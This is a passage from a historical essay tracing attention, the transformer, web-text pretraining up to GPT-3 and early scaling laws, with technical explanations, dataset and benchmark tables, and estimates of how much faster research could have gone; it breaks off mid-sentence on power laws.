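The other design, in *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014), came closer to Bahdanau's. It gave a network a memory it could read and write. To read, the network compares a vector with every row of the memory, applies softmax to the similarities and takes the weighted sum of the rows. These are Bahdanau's second and third steps with a different way of scoring. The network can also erase and add entries, or move from one memory location to the next. Bahdanau called it exactly the same idea as his, reached for a different reason. Graves and colleagues cite his paper as a precursor, so they knew of it by the time they published.

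### Fast weights and the priority dispute

In *Munich 1991*, Schmidhuber places the origin much earlier, describing a system he published on 26 March 1991 as the first kind of transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

The system, now known as a fast weight programmer, consists of two networks. The first has ordinary weights and changes the second network's weights as each item of input arrives. To do this, it produces two vectors, now called a key and a value, multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key, and adds the resulting table to the second network's weights. To look something up, the second network multiplies its weights by another vector, the query.

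Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, work out what this lookup returns:

output = (*k*₁·*q*)*v*₁ + (*k*₂·*q*)*v*₂ + … + (*k*ₙ·*q*)*v*ₙ

*k*·*q* measures how well a key matches the query, so the output is a weighted sum of the stored values, as in attention but without softmax. In the "black cat" example, where the three matches are 0, 1 and 3, fast weights multiply the values by those numbers directly. Dividing by the total would give weights of 0, 0.25 and 0.75, whereas softmax gives 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84.

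Without softmax, the network can add everything into one table of fixed size, so the computation needed to read a text grows only in proportion to its length. But once the table holds more items than there are numbers in a key, the items start to interfere with one another. Attention avoids this by storing each item separately, but it has to compare every query with every item.

The proof by Schlag and colleagues covers a later, simplified form of self-attention, in which the words of a text attend to one another, and it holds except for the normalisation that makes the weights add up to 1. The proof does not make the 1991 system equivalent to Bahdanau's, which uses softmax and computes its scores with a small network. The 1991 system also had no separate step for producing queries. akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, adds that the terms "linear attention" and "linear Transformer" became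 popular only much later, though Schmidhuber wrote of learned "internal spotlights of attention" in 1993.

Schmidhuber has a good claim to an early form of learned lookup by weighted sum. But Bahdanau and his co-authors did not cite that work, and Bahdanau's email describes a different route to attention, so it does not count as a historical dependency here.

### The two counts

Attention appeared a little over 17 years after the translators of June 1997 but only three months after the encoder-decoder of June 2014.

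In the historical count, the last prerequisite for this step was the encoder-decoder of June 2014, which leaves three months after readiness. Bahdanau had helped build that network, so he could have started somewhat earlier. The encoder-decoder used text that the organisers of a translation workshop had released early in 2014, but its design, apart from small refinements, dates from 1997. The count therefore treats about sixteen and a half years as a wait for data and leaves about eight months after readiness.

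The strict count leaves out the workshop's release because much of the text was older. It also leaves out the June 2014 network, because Google's team did well with LSTMs and Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that LSTM units could replace their own. Compute was the main thing missing in 1997. Judging from the layer sizes and the number of training sentences, the 4.6-day run with attention took on the order of 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would have taken a 1997 workstation decades. The GTX 580, the card used for AlexNet, had roughly a third of the nominal speed of the card used for that run and could have finished in about two weeks.

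That puts the strict ready date at January 2011, after a wait of about thirteen and a half years. Attention appeared three years and eight months later. For the first 21 of those months, AlexNet had not won, and few people working on translation had reason to pursue large neural networks. The bottleneck was also hard to see before anyone had trained an encoder-decoder on long sentences, so a team starting in 2011 would have had to build one first and see it fail. If the work in that period had gone ten times faster, attention could have appeared around May 2011. Under the historical count, the same speed-up would have gained about seven months.

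## From attention to the transformer, 2014 to 2017

The attention-based translation model of September 2014 still relied on recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. In June 2017, eight researchers working at Google published *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which described a translation model with no recurrent network and named the design the transformer. Moving from the first model to the second took 33 months, and almost none of that time was spent waiting for hardware or data.

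### The transformer block

The transformer is built around self-attention, which relates the words of a single text to one another. For example, Vaswani and colleagues found that their trained network linked the verb "making" to the words "more difficult" several words later in the same sentence.

Each word enters the transformer as a vector of 512 numbers. A layer of the encoder updates all the vectors as follows:

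1. It multiplies each word's vector by three tables of learned weights, which produces a query, a key and a value.
2. It scores every pair of words by the dot product of one word's query and the other's key, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It then divides the score by √*d*ₖ, where *d*ₖ is the number of entries in a key.
3. Softmax turns each word's scores into weights, and the layer takes the weighted sum of the values.
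4. Eight "heads" carry out the first three steps side by side, each with its own weights and with keys of 64 numbers. The layer joins their outputs and converts them back to 512 numbers per word.
5. It adds the result to the vector that came in, which is a residual connection, and rescales the numbers in the sum to a standard average and spread, which is layer normalization.
6. A small network processes each word separately. It expands the vector to 2,048 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the vector back to 512. The layer then adds and normalizes again.

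Steps 2 and 3 fit into one formula:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

The rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values of all the words, so *QK*ᵀ is a table with a score for every pair of words.

Dividing by √*d*ₖ keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a variance of *d*ₖ. With 64 entries, scores of about 8 are therefore common. If one word scores 8 and another 0, softmax gives the first 99.97% of the weight. A small change in either score then barely changes the weights, so backpropagation produces very small gradients. Dividing by √64 = 8 changes the scores to 1 and 0 and the weights to 73% and 27%.

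The encoder and decoder each stack six of these layers. Each decoder layer has an extra step that attends to the encoder's output, as in the 2014 design. During training, the decoder receives the whole correct translation at once, so a mask sets the scores of later words to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Without the mask, the network could copy the next word.

Self-attention by itself ignores word order. "Attention Is All You Need" therefore encodes each word's position as a vector, using sines and cosines of different wavelengths, and adds that vector to the word's embedding.

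### Why it suits GPUs

A recurrent layer cannot compute its state for the thirtieth word until it has finished the twenty-ninth. It therefore requires at least *n* sequential operations for a sentence of *n* words, no matter how many processors the machine has. Self-attention requires only a constant number of sequential operations, because one matrix multiplication produces the attention scores for all pairs of words.

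Comparing every pair of words in a text of *n* words adds about *n*²*d* operations, where *d* is the number of entries in each word's vector. For 30 words and *d* = 512, this is about 0.46 million operations, compared with *nd*², or about 7.9 million, for a recurrent layer. The comparisons take more operations than the recurrent layer only when the text has more words than each vector has entries, which is rare for single sentences.

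Noam Shazeer, one of the eight, gave another reason in The Batch's interview *AI Transformed*. Current chips do arithmetic quickly but move data slowly. When a program multiplies a single vector by a table of weights, it spends 99% of the time reading the table from memory. An LSTM does this for every word, so it must process many sentences together to make each reading worthwhile, and their intermediate results fill the memory. During training, a transformer uses each reading for all the words of a sentence, but when it translates a new sentence, it still produces one word at a time.

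Other groups were working on the same problem. In October 2016, Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues pointed out in *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* that recurrent networks are inherently serial and that a signal between two related words must pass through every word in between. Their translator, ByteNet, used convolutions instead. Gehring, Auli and colleagues presented a second convolutional translator, ConvS2S, in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), less than two weeks before the transformer team's deadline. Both designs process all positions at once in training, but each convolution covers only a few words, so linking distant words takes several layers, whereas self-attention links any two words in one layer.

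### Results

Vaswani and colleagues trained a base model for 12 hours and a big one for 3.5 days, both on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. They compared the results with ConvS2S and with an LSTM translator that Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) had built for Google's translation service and described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*.

| System | English–German BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) | English–French BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
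|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system, 2016 | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The big Transformer had the best scores on both English-to-German and English-to-French translation, and for French it used about a sixth of the compute of Google's earlier system. The base model set a record for German but not for French. The compute figures are training time multiplied by the number of GPUs and an estimate of each GPU's speed, so they measure hardware use more than the arithmetic each network performed.

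### The ingredients and their dates

Most of the transformer's parts had already appeared in earlier papers. *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (Cheng, Dong and Lapata, 2016) added self-attention to an LSTM, so that the network could use the stored states of all earlier words when processing each new one. This lowered perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, from 115 to 108 on a standard set of news text, but the network still processed the text one word at a time.

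Five months later, *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) dropped recurrence. Its model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. It used attention to match the words of the two sentences, compared each matched pair separately and added up the results. It was right 86.3% of the time with 382,000 parameters, the same accuracy that Cheng and colleagues had reached with 3.4 million. Adding self-attention within each sentence raised the figure to 86.8%. Jakob Uszkoreit, a member of this group, later proposed the transformer.

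The dot-product score also came from earlier work. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Britz, Goldie and colleagues, 2017) credits a multiplicative score to *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015). This score takes less computation than the small network used in 2014.

| Ingredient or rival | Function | Date |
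|---|---|---|
| Adam | Sets a separate step size for each parameter in training | December 2014 |
| Multiplicative attention | Scores matches by multiplication | August 2015 |
| Byte-pair encoding in translation | Splits rare words into common fragments | August 2015 |
| Label smoothing | Trains the network to be slightly less than certain | December 2015 |
| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output | December 2015 |
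| Self-attention in an LSTM | Relates the words of one text | January 2016 |
| Attention without recurrence | Compares sentences in parallel | June 2016 |
| Layer normalization | Keeps the numbers in a deep network in range | July 2016 |
| P100 GPU | Runs about 3.4 times as fast as the K80 of 2014 | Announced April 2016, in eight-card machines that summer |
| ByteNet | Translates with convolutions | October 2016 |
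| ConvS2S | Translates with convolutions and attention | May 2017 |

### Which ingredients were indispensable

Two groups removed or replaced parts of the transformer one at a time. Vaswani and colleagues used their base model, and Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) used the big model in *The Best of Both Worlds*. The two columns show scores for different languages, so they are not comparable with each other.

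| Change | BLEU, base model, English–German | BLEU, big model, English–French |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 40.73 |
| One attention head | 24.9 | 39.83 |
| No label smoothing | 25.3 | 40.49 |
| No dropout | 24.6 | – |
| Learned position vectors instead of waves | 25.7 | – |
| No layer normalization | – | Training broke down |

Most of the changes lowered the score by a point or less, so a transformer without label smoothing or multiple heads would still have beaten the earlier systems on German. Word fragments also helped but were replaceable. In tests by Wu and colleagues, an LSTM translator scored 24.61 on German with fragments and 23.12 with whole words. Their method of splitting words came from a 2012 speech recognition project, so fragments were available before byte-pair encoding.

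Layer normalization mattered much more. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) also reports that transformer training fails without it, but that a simpler form of rescaling works about as well. Chen and colleagues thought that adjusting other parts of the model might have made training work. Gehring and colleagues had trained a deep translation model without layer normalization by choosing the starting weights carefully, scaling the outputs and using weight normalization, a method from February 2016. A transformer therefore needs something to keep its values in range, but not necessarily layer normalization.

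The evidence on residual connections comes from recurrent translation models. Wu and colleagues found that plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers and very poorly beyond eight. Britz and colleagues trained three eight-layer decoders. The one without residual connections scored 1.4 BLEU, and the two with them scored 17 and 21. The transformer's decoder has 18 steps of attention or word-by-word processing, so it almost certainly needed residual connections. Highway connections, a similar device from May 2015, might have worked instead.

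Self-attention mattered less for translation quality than the 2017 scores suggested. Chen and colleagues, whose group included two of the transformer's inventors, gave an LSTM translator the transformer's supporting techniques, including several attention heads, layer normalization and label smoothing. It scored 41.00 on French against the big transformer's 40.73, and 28.49 on German against 27.94. Domhan (2018), in *How Much Attention Do You Need?*, likewise brought recurrent and convolutional translators without self-attention very close to the transformer's performance, and found that self-attention mattered more in the encoder than in the decoder.

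The LSTM translator used more hardware than the transformer. For French, it trained on 32 GPUs for 120 hours, while the transformer trained on 16 GPUs for the same time. For German, the LSTM used 1,280 GPU-hours and the transformer used 768. At this size, the main benefit of self-attention was speed. Its larger advantage over recurrent networks appeared later, in much bigger models.

### From Uszkoreit's idea to the deadline

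By his own account, Uszkoreit began thinking about self-attention around 2014, while working on question answering in Google's search engine. He suspected it could replace recurrent networks altogether and would run well on parallel chips. He persuaded a few colleagues to run the tests that led to the June 2016 paper. They then turned to using the method in Google's products, and none wanted to try it on longer texts. Even his father, a well-known computational linguist, was sceptical about discarding the existing designs.

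Later in 2016 Uszkoreit suggested self-attention over lunch to Illia Polosukhin, whose search team needed a method that could produce answers within milliseconds. Ashish Vaswani joined them, and the three wrote a design document that already used the name "transformers". Niki Parmar and Llion Jones joined next, then Łukasz Kaiser and his intern Aidan Gomez, who merged their own project into the effort. The early models roughly matched the best alternatives to LSTMs at translation but did not beat LSTMs themselves, and progress stalled.

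Shazeer joined in 2017 after he overheard colleagues in a corridor talking about replacing LSTMs with attention, as he also told The Batch. *Transformers*, a *Financial Times* article, similarly describes a chance conversation that led to months of collaboration that year. Shazeer wrote his own version of the code, and the results improved sharply. The group then worked towards the 19 May submission deadline for the field's main conference. In the last weeks they added, removed and swapped components to see which helped, and the final French scores arrived minutes before the deadline.

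Most of these recollections come from years later, after the transformer had made all eight famous. A footnote in the 2017 paper is better evidence, and it supports their main points. It credits Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks, Vaswani and Polosukhin with building the first models, and Shazeer with the scaled dot product, the multiple heads and the position vectors. It also says that Kaiser and Gomez's new software sped up the research massively, so part of the sprint depended on tools the team first had to write.

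### How run length limits experiments

This kind of trial and error is largely sequential, because each result suggests what to try next. Gomez recalled noticing odd behaviour, tracing it to a mistake such as a missing mask, fixing it and moving on. The length of a training run therefore limits how many of these steps researchers can complete in a given period.

Training runs had been long since the beginning of neural translation. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reports runs of 10 to 14 days on eight GPUs. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) reports that the translation company needed almost a month on one GPU and hoped to get below a week. A year after the transformer, Ott, Edunov and colleagues matched its German score in under five hours on eight GPUs, using less precise arithmetic and larger batches of text (*Scaling Neural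 Machine Translation*, 2018). The last column of the table shows how many complete runs fit end to end into twelve weeks.

| System | Hardware | Length of one run | Runs in twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM translator, 2014 | 8 GPUs | 10–14 days | 6–8 |
| SYSTRAN, 2016 | 1 GPU | Almost a month | About 3 |
| Google's LSTM system, 2016, French | 96 GPUs | About 6 days | 14 |
| ConvS2S, 2017, French | 8 GPUs | About 37 days | 2 |
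| Transformer, base, 2017 | 8 GPUs | 12 hours | 168 |
| Ott and colleagues, 2018, German | 8 GPUs | Under 5 hours | Over 400 |

Comparing 14 runs with 168 somewhat exaggerates the transformer's advantage, because the six-day run used the French data, which had about eight times as many sentence pairs as the German data on which the team tested its variants. Based on the compute estimate, Google's German model would have taken about one day on the same 96 GPUs, allowing 84 runs in twelve weeks. But few teams had 96 GPUs for one experiment. On eight of those GPUs, the German model would have taken about twelve days, 24 times as long as the base transformer. The faster P100 accounts for a factor of 3.4 in that difference, and the new design and training method for a factor of seven.

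Wu and colleagues wrote that long training times slowed both experiments and innovation, and Britz and colleagues wrote that the cost of training confined researchers to established designs. Britz and colleagues still completed several hundred runs, using over 250,000 GPU-hours at Google. A large budget can pay for many experiments in parallel, but they can't build on one another's results. Teams can also stop bad runs early or test ideas on smaller models, so the numbers in the table are not strict limits.

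The benefit of faster thinking also depends on run length. Suppose a team spends 12 hours thinking after each run. If a run takes 12 hours, a full cycle takes a day. Thinking ten times faster cuts that to 13.2 hours, so the team completes twelve weeks of work in under seven. If a run takes six days, the same speedup shortens the cycle only from 6.5 days to about 6, a saving of 7%.

### The two counts

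In the historical count, the last prerequisites were layer normalization and machines with eight P100s, which arrived within weeks of each other in the summer of 2016. The wait for hardware therefore lasted a month or two at most, and the transformer appeared about ten months after all the prerequisites were in place. In the count, layer normalization depends on batch normalization, which dates from early 2015, and neither method required a new chip or dataset. People's work therefore took up about 31 of the 33 months, and some of it was done by groups with no connection to Google's team.

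The strict count leaves out the P100 because older GPUs could have trained the base model. Judging by the GPU speeds that Vaswani and colleagues used, eight K40s, on sale since late 2013, could have done it in about 31 hours, and cards from 2012 could have done it in a longer run. The German and French training texts were available by 2014. No step in the chain had to wait for hardware or data, so all 33 months came after the prerequisites were in place.

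If researchers had thought ten times faster, the transformer could have appeared around September 2016 under the historical count, about nine months early, since the P100 would still have arrived that summer. Under the strict count, it could have appeared around the end of 2014, two and a half years early. That is a loose upper limit on the time saved, because residual connections, layer normalization and the transformer itself all required training runs.

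The dates from the last year roughly separate the time spent on persuasion from the time spent on experiments. Uszkoreit had already spent time recruiting colleagues for the small test of June 2016, and afterward he spent up to half a year finding people who would take the idea further. Building the first models and getting past the plateau took until early 2017, and the sprint lasted about twelve weeks. Faster GPUs would have shortened the sprint but not the search for collaborators. One willing colleague in the summer of 2016 could have saved several months, because the small test had already worked and layer normalization came out in July.

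## Web text, benchmarks and language model pretraining

The 2017 transformer was trained on sentences that people had translated. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was a much larger transformer trained on ordinary text, most of it from the web. It could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic when a user described the task or gave a few examples. Much of its training text had been online for years, so the steps that led to GPT-3 are a good test of the popular claim that AI advances are held up until the right datasets exist.

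GPT-3 was created through pretraining, a first stage in which a language model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Nobody has to label the examples, because the correct answers are already in the text.

### Text collected for other purposes

Translation networks need a parallel corpus, a collection of text in which every sentence appears in two languages. Parliaments and international organisations produce such text for their own members. Philipp Koehn built Europarl from the proceedings of the European Parliament. The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), held yearly since 2006, offered Europarl and other collections as training text for a contest. In the 2014 English-French data, Bahdanau and colleagues counted 61 million words from Europarl, 421 million from the United Nations, 5.5 million from news commentary and about 360 million from web crawls.

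Language models need text in only one language, which is much easier to find.

| Corpus | Date | Size | Builder and original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | From 2008 | 45 terabytes of text in the 2016–2019 portion OpenAI used | A non-profit; an open archive of the web |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | December 2013 | About 0.8 billion words | A Google-led group; comparing language models on WMT's news text |
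| BooksCorpus | June 2015 | 0.8 billion words, 11,000 books | Toronto and MIT researchers; matching books to films |
| WikiText-103 | September 2016 | 0.1 billion words | Salesforce; testing language models on long passages |
| WebText | Links up to December 2017 | 40 gigabytes, 8 million pages | OpenAI; training GPT-2 |
| C4 | October 2019 | About 750 gigabytes | Google; training its T5 model on a cleaned month of Common Crawl |
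| GPT-3's filtered crawl | May 2020 | 570 gigabytes | OpenAI; training GPT-3 |

According to *Subspace Chronicles* (2023), BooksCorpus was built to train a program that could align passages in books with scenes in their film adaptations. Its builders later stopped distributing it, so *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) had to collect the books again.

A corpus's original purpose could also make it less useful for pretraining. The One Billion Word Benchmark contains shuffled sentences, so a model can't learn from it how one sentence follows another. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) wrote in *BERT* that it was critical to use whole documents instead.

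### From film reviews to BERT

In November 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le of Google published *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*. They trained an LSTM to reproduce unlabelled film reviews, then used its weights to initialise a network that classified reviews as favourable or unfavourable. This network misclassified about 7% of the test reviews, compared with 13.5% for a randomly initialised one.

The next major steps came more than two years later. In January 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder presented ULMFiT, an LSTM pretrained on Wikipedia and adaptable to many kinds of text classification. With 100 labelled examples, it matched a network trained from scratch on up to 100 times as many. In February, the Allen Institute for AI presented ELMo, which ran one LSTM forwards and another backwards through a sentence and passed their internal states to other programs as extra input.

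OpenAI's GPT-1 replaced the LSTM with a transformer in June 2018. It processed text from left to right, so each word's vector could include information only from earlier words. BERT, which Google published that October, used the words on both sides. To keep the network from copying the answers, Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the words and hid most of them. Given "he bought a gallon [gap] milk", the network had to fill in "of". BERT improved a little more slowly at first because it learned from fewer words per sentence, but it soon overtook a left-to-right model.

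| Model | Date | Training text | Size | Hardware or compute | Missing a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Le's LSTM | November 2015 | Film reviews and other sets | One layer | – | Nothing essential |
| ULMFiT | January 2018 | WikiText-103 | Three layers | – | Newer methods against overfitting |
| ELMo | February 2018 | One Billion Word Benchmark | 94 million parameters | 3 GPUs, two weeks | Nothing essential |
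| GPT-1 | June 2018 | BooksCorpus | 117 million | 8 GPUs, one month | The transformer, published that very month |
| BERT, large | October 2018 | BooksCorpus and Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words | 340 million | 5.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | GPT-1 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | WebText | 1.5 billion | About 10²¹ FLOP | GPT-1, Google's TPU v3 chip |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Filtered crawl, WebText2, books, Wikipedia | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | Scaling laws, Microsoft's cluster |

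*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) provides the compute figures for BERT and GPT-3, and the figure for GPT-2 is Dynomight's estimate. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute.

A lack of text did not delay any of these models up to BERT. BooksCorpus was three years old when OpenAI used it for GPT-1, and the One Billion Word Benchmark was four years old when ELMo appeared. Training ELMo took two weeks on three GPUs, which would also have been feasible in 2016. Pretraining with LSTMs could have spread at least a year sooner.

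### Filtering the web

OpenAI wanted to train GPT-2 on text about as many subjects as possible. Common Crawl was far larger than any existing corpus for language models, but *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that much of it was unusable, as an earlier group had also found. Paying people to sort it would have been too expensive, so the team used votes on Reddit, a site where people share and rate links, as a filter. They collected the pages behind 45 million links with a score of at least three, then removed duplicates to create WebText. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* calls this use of Reddit's votes the key innovation behind the dataset.

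OpenAI then used WebText to help filter Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from raw crawled pages, kept mainly the crawled pages that resembled the first three, and removed near-duplicates. Filtering and deduplication reduced the data from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, or about 410 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). GPT-3's main corpus therefore depended on WebText and, through it, on a decade of Reddit votes.

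Even after this filtering, OpenAI had more text than it used. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training covered less than half of the filtered crawl, but went through the smaller WebText2 almost three times. Radford and colleagues had earlier reported that all their GPT-2 models still underfit WebText and that the largest was still improving with more training. By 2019 the researchers lacked the compute to make full use of their text. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2.

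### How benchmarks make an advance visible

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an agreed way to score the answers. Without a shared benchmark, groups that use different training text can't tell whose method is better. The 2014 WMT test sets let readers directly compare Google's LSTMs, attention and the transformer, which separate teams built over three years. A benchmark can determine how soon other people notice that a model is better and start to build on it, though training the model doesn't require one.

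GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, came out in April 2018, two months before GPT-1. Its organisers kept the test answers on a server so that entrants could not tune their programs to them. Devlin and colleagues reported average scores on eight of the tasks. A system using ELMo scored 71.0 and GPT-1 scored 75.1. The best earlier systems for each task averaged 74.0, so GPT-1 looked like a modest improvement that replaced many separate designs with one. The smaller version of BERT scored 79.6 and the larger 82.1.

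Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as GPT-1 to allow a fair comparison, but BERT had four times as much text and processed four times as many words per training step. By removing parts of the method one at a time, they found that most of the gain came from reading in both directions and from the new training tasks. More training still helped, and RoBERTa soon improved on BERT with additional data, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). RoBERTa also used eight times the compute, by Brown and colleagues' figures.

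A test's format can also hide progress, as happened with LAMBADA, in which a model must predict the last word of a passage. GPT-2 often predicted a word that fitted but could not end the sentence, because nothing in the input indicated that the sentence had to stop there. Filtering out such words raised its accuracy from 53% to 63%. In early 2020, another group noted that doubling a model's size had added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA and argued that continuing to expand hardware and datasets was not the way forward. Brown and colleagues then rewrote the test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise and gave GPT-3 a few solved examples first. GPT-3 scored 86.4%, 18 points above the previous record, which suggests that part of the apparent limit of scaling was due to the test's format.

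Web text created a new problem for benchmarks because the training data may contain the answers. Radford and colleagues removed Wikipedia from WebText partly for this reason. Brown and colleagues tried to remove passages that matched test questions from GPT-3's corpus, but a bug left some in, and the team could not afford to train the model again. They dropped several tests whose questions were almost all in the training text. On LAMBADA, 43% of the questions overlapped with the training text, but GPT-3 scored 86.0% on the rest, so the overlap made little difference on that test.

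### The claim that datasets set the pace

In his 2016 Edge essay, Wissner-Gross examined the ages of the algorithms and datasets behind six famous results. He concluded that the algorithms behind future breakthroughs may already be in the literature, and suggested that building datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold. He wrote that, with the right training text, existing algorithms and hardware might be able to write long creative works or pass standard exams within a few years.

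In all six cases the dataset was newer than the algorithm. Six coin tosses all come up heads only once in 64 tries, so this would be good evidence if he had fixed the cases and the rules for dating them in advance. But he chose famous successes whose history he knew, which left out datasets that lay unused for years. The algorithms' ages also depend on which paper is treated as the source. GoogLeNet's algorithm is 25 years old if it starts with the convolutional networks of 1989 and two years old if it starts with AlexNet, and this change lowers the average age of the six algorithms from 18 years to 14.

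GPT-1 and BERT came after the essay and don't fit the pattern. Both used a transformer design less than a year and a half old and a book collection more than three years old. The pattern returns if next-word prediction, which goes back to Shannon's work in the 1940s, is counted as the algorithm. The dataset's age also depends on which date is used. GPT-3's crawled pages were under a year old if dated by the newest ones, and twelve years old if dated from Common Crawl's first records.

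In a 2025 essay, reprinted by Freethink as *There are no new ideas in AI*, Jack Morris starts from Shannon's work and argues that the ideas behind language models existed by the 1990s. He attributes each major breakthrough since then to the first large-scale use of a new source of data: ImageNet, then the web, then human judgements of text, then programs that check answers. He thinks that without transformers, researchers might have trained models on web data using LSTMs or something else. He mentions a team that spent about a year on a different type of network and eventually matched a BERT-like transformer trained on the same data.

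That example shows that another design can reach the same quality, but the compute required also matters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and transformers and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They estimate that an LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much compute as a transformer at 2017 levels. At that ratio, an LSTM as good as GPT-3 would have taken some 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than anyone was using in 2020. The figure is an extrapolation from much smaller runs, but it suggests that the web was of limited use for training until the transformer was invented, and Morris himself writes that transformers "unlocked" it.

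Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for much of the improvement that forecasters credit to algorithms. Forecasters often count any gain that extra compute doesn't explain as algorithmic. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to a larger training set that matches the tested skills more closely. He offered no measurements, but proposed testing the idea by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

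*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, combines public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public corpora from the same years and tests the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. It measures compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for the same performance. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and newer designs gave 3.7.

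This supports Millidge's view for small models, but the largest runs used about a hundredth of GPT-2's compute. The team notes that small models benefit more from careful text selection, and that much design work goes into making very large runs possible at all. The comparison also starts with GPT-2, so it leaves out the change from LSTMs to transformers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that data quality and scale-dependent designs both matter, but that probably neither fully explains the measured gains.

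Data can also improve without any waiting. Most of the corpora in the experiment are selections from the same Common Crawl, so the gain came largely from better filtering software, which people had to devise and test. In a comment the team cites, Ryan Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could test such filters by experiment. Under the timing rule, that work counts as time after readiness. By contrast, training has to wait for text or solutions that experts have not yet written. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which training requires millions of records of people doing every job, and concludes that this requirement would slow rapid AI progress but not stop it.

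### The two counts

The chain from Dai and Le's paper to GPT-3 lasted about 55 months, from November 2015 to May 2020.

In the historical count, the last prerequisite for GPT-3 was OpenAI's scaling-law paper of January 2020, which built on GPT-2. GPT-2 needed GPT-1 and the TPU v3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) lists the TPU v3 as the chip used to train GPT-2. Google opened that chip to outside customers in October 2018, four months after GPT-1. GPT-1 needed the transformer, which had to wait a month or two for the P100. Waits for prerequisites total about six months, all for chips, while 49 months passed after the prerequisites were ready. But OpenAI's staff knew their scaling results before publishing them, so Microsoft's cluster may have been the last prerequisite for GPT-3. If the cluster was ready only at the end of 2019, the wait since GPT-2 adds about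 ten months, for a total of 16.

The strict count leaves out the TPU v3 and the scaling laws, since OpenAI could have trained a large model without either. It also leaves out WebText, because Wikipedia and books could have served as examples for the filter. It keeps the transformer and the V100, the GPU used for GPT-3. Running at 30% of their nominal speed, 1,000 V100s would have finished the training run in a little over three months. The same number of P100s would have taken roughly ten times as long. Cloud customers could rent V100s from October 2017, four months after the transformer appeared. The strict count therefore has a four-month wait for the V100 and about 51 months after both requirements were available, assuming someone would have paid for a run of that size in 2017.

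Ten times faster thinking would have cut those 51 months by less than nine-tenths. The transformer would have appeared much sooner, but the V100 would still have arrived in October 2017. Only the 31 months after that date could shrink, to about three, putting GPT-3 in early 2018, about 28 months early. Under the historical count, the TPU v3 would still have arrived in October 2018 and GPT-3 would have followed that December, about 17 months early. If Microsoft's cluster was ready only at the end of 2019, GPT-3 would have arrived four to five months early. As in the earlier chains, these gains are upper limits.

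## Scaling laws from early learning curves to the Chinchilla correction

With the compute it used for GPT-3, OpenAI could have trained a model less than a third of the size on more than three times as much text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had just published a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), and it favoured large models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022) that a smaller model trained on more text would have performed better. The correction took 26 months, although later replications suggest that a small team could have found it with a tiny fraction of GPT-3's compute.

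### Power laws

The usual measure of a language model's error is its loss. At each position in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. No model can reach zero loss, because text is partly unpredictable.

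Most scaling laws are power laws, in which the loss is proportional to some quantity *x* raised to a fixed power:

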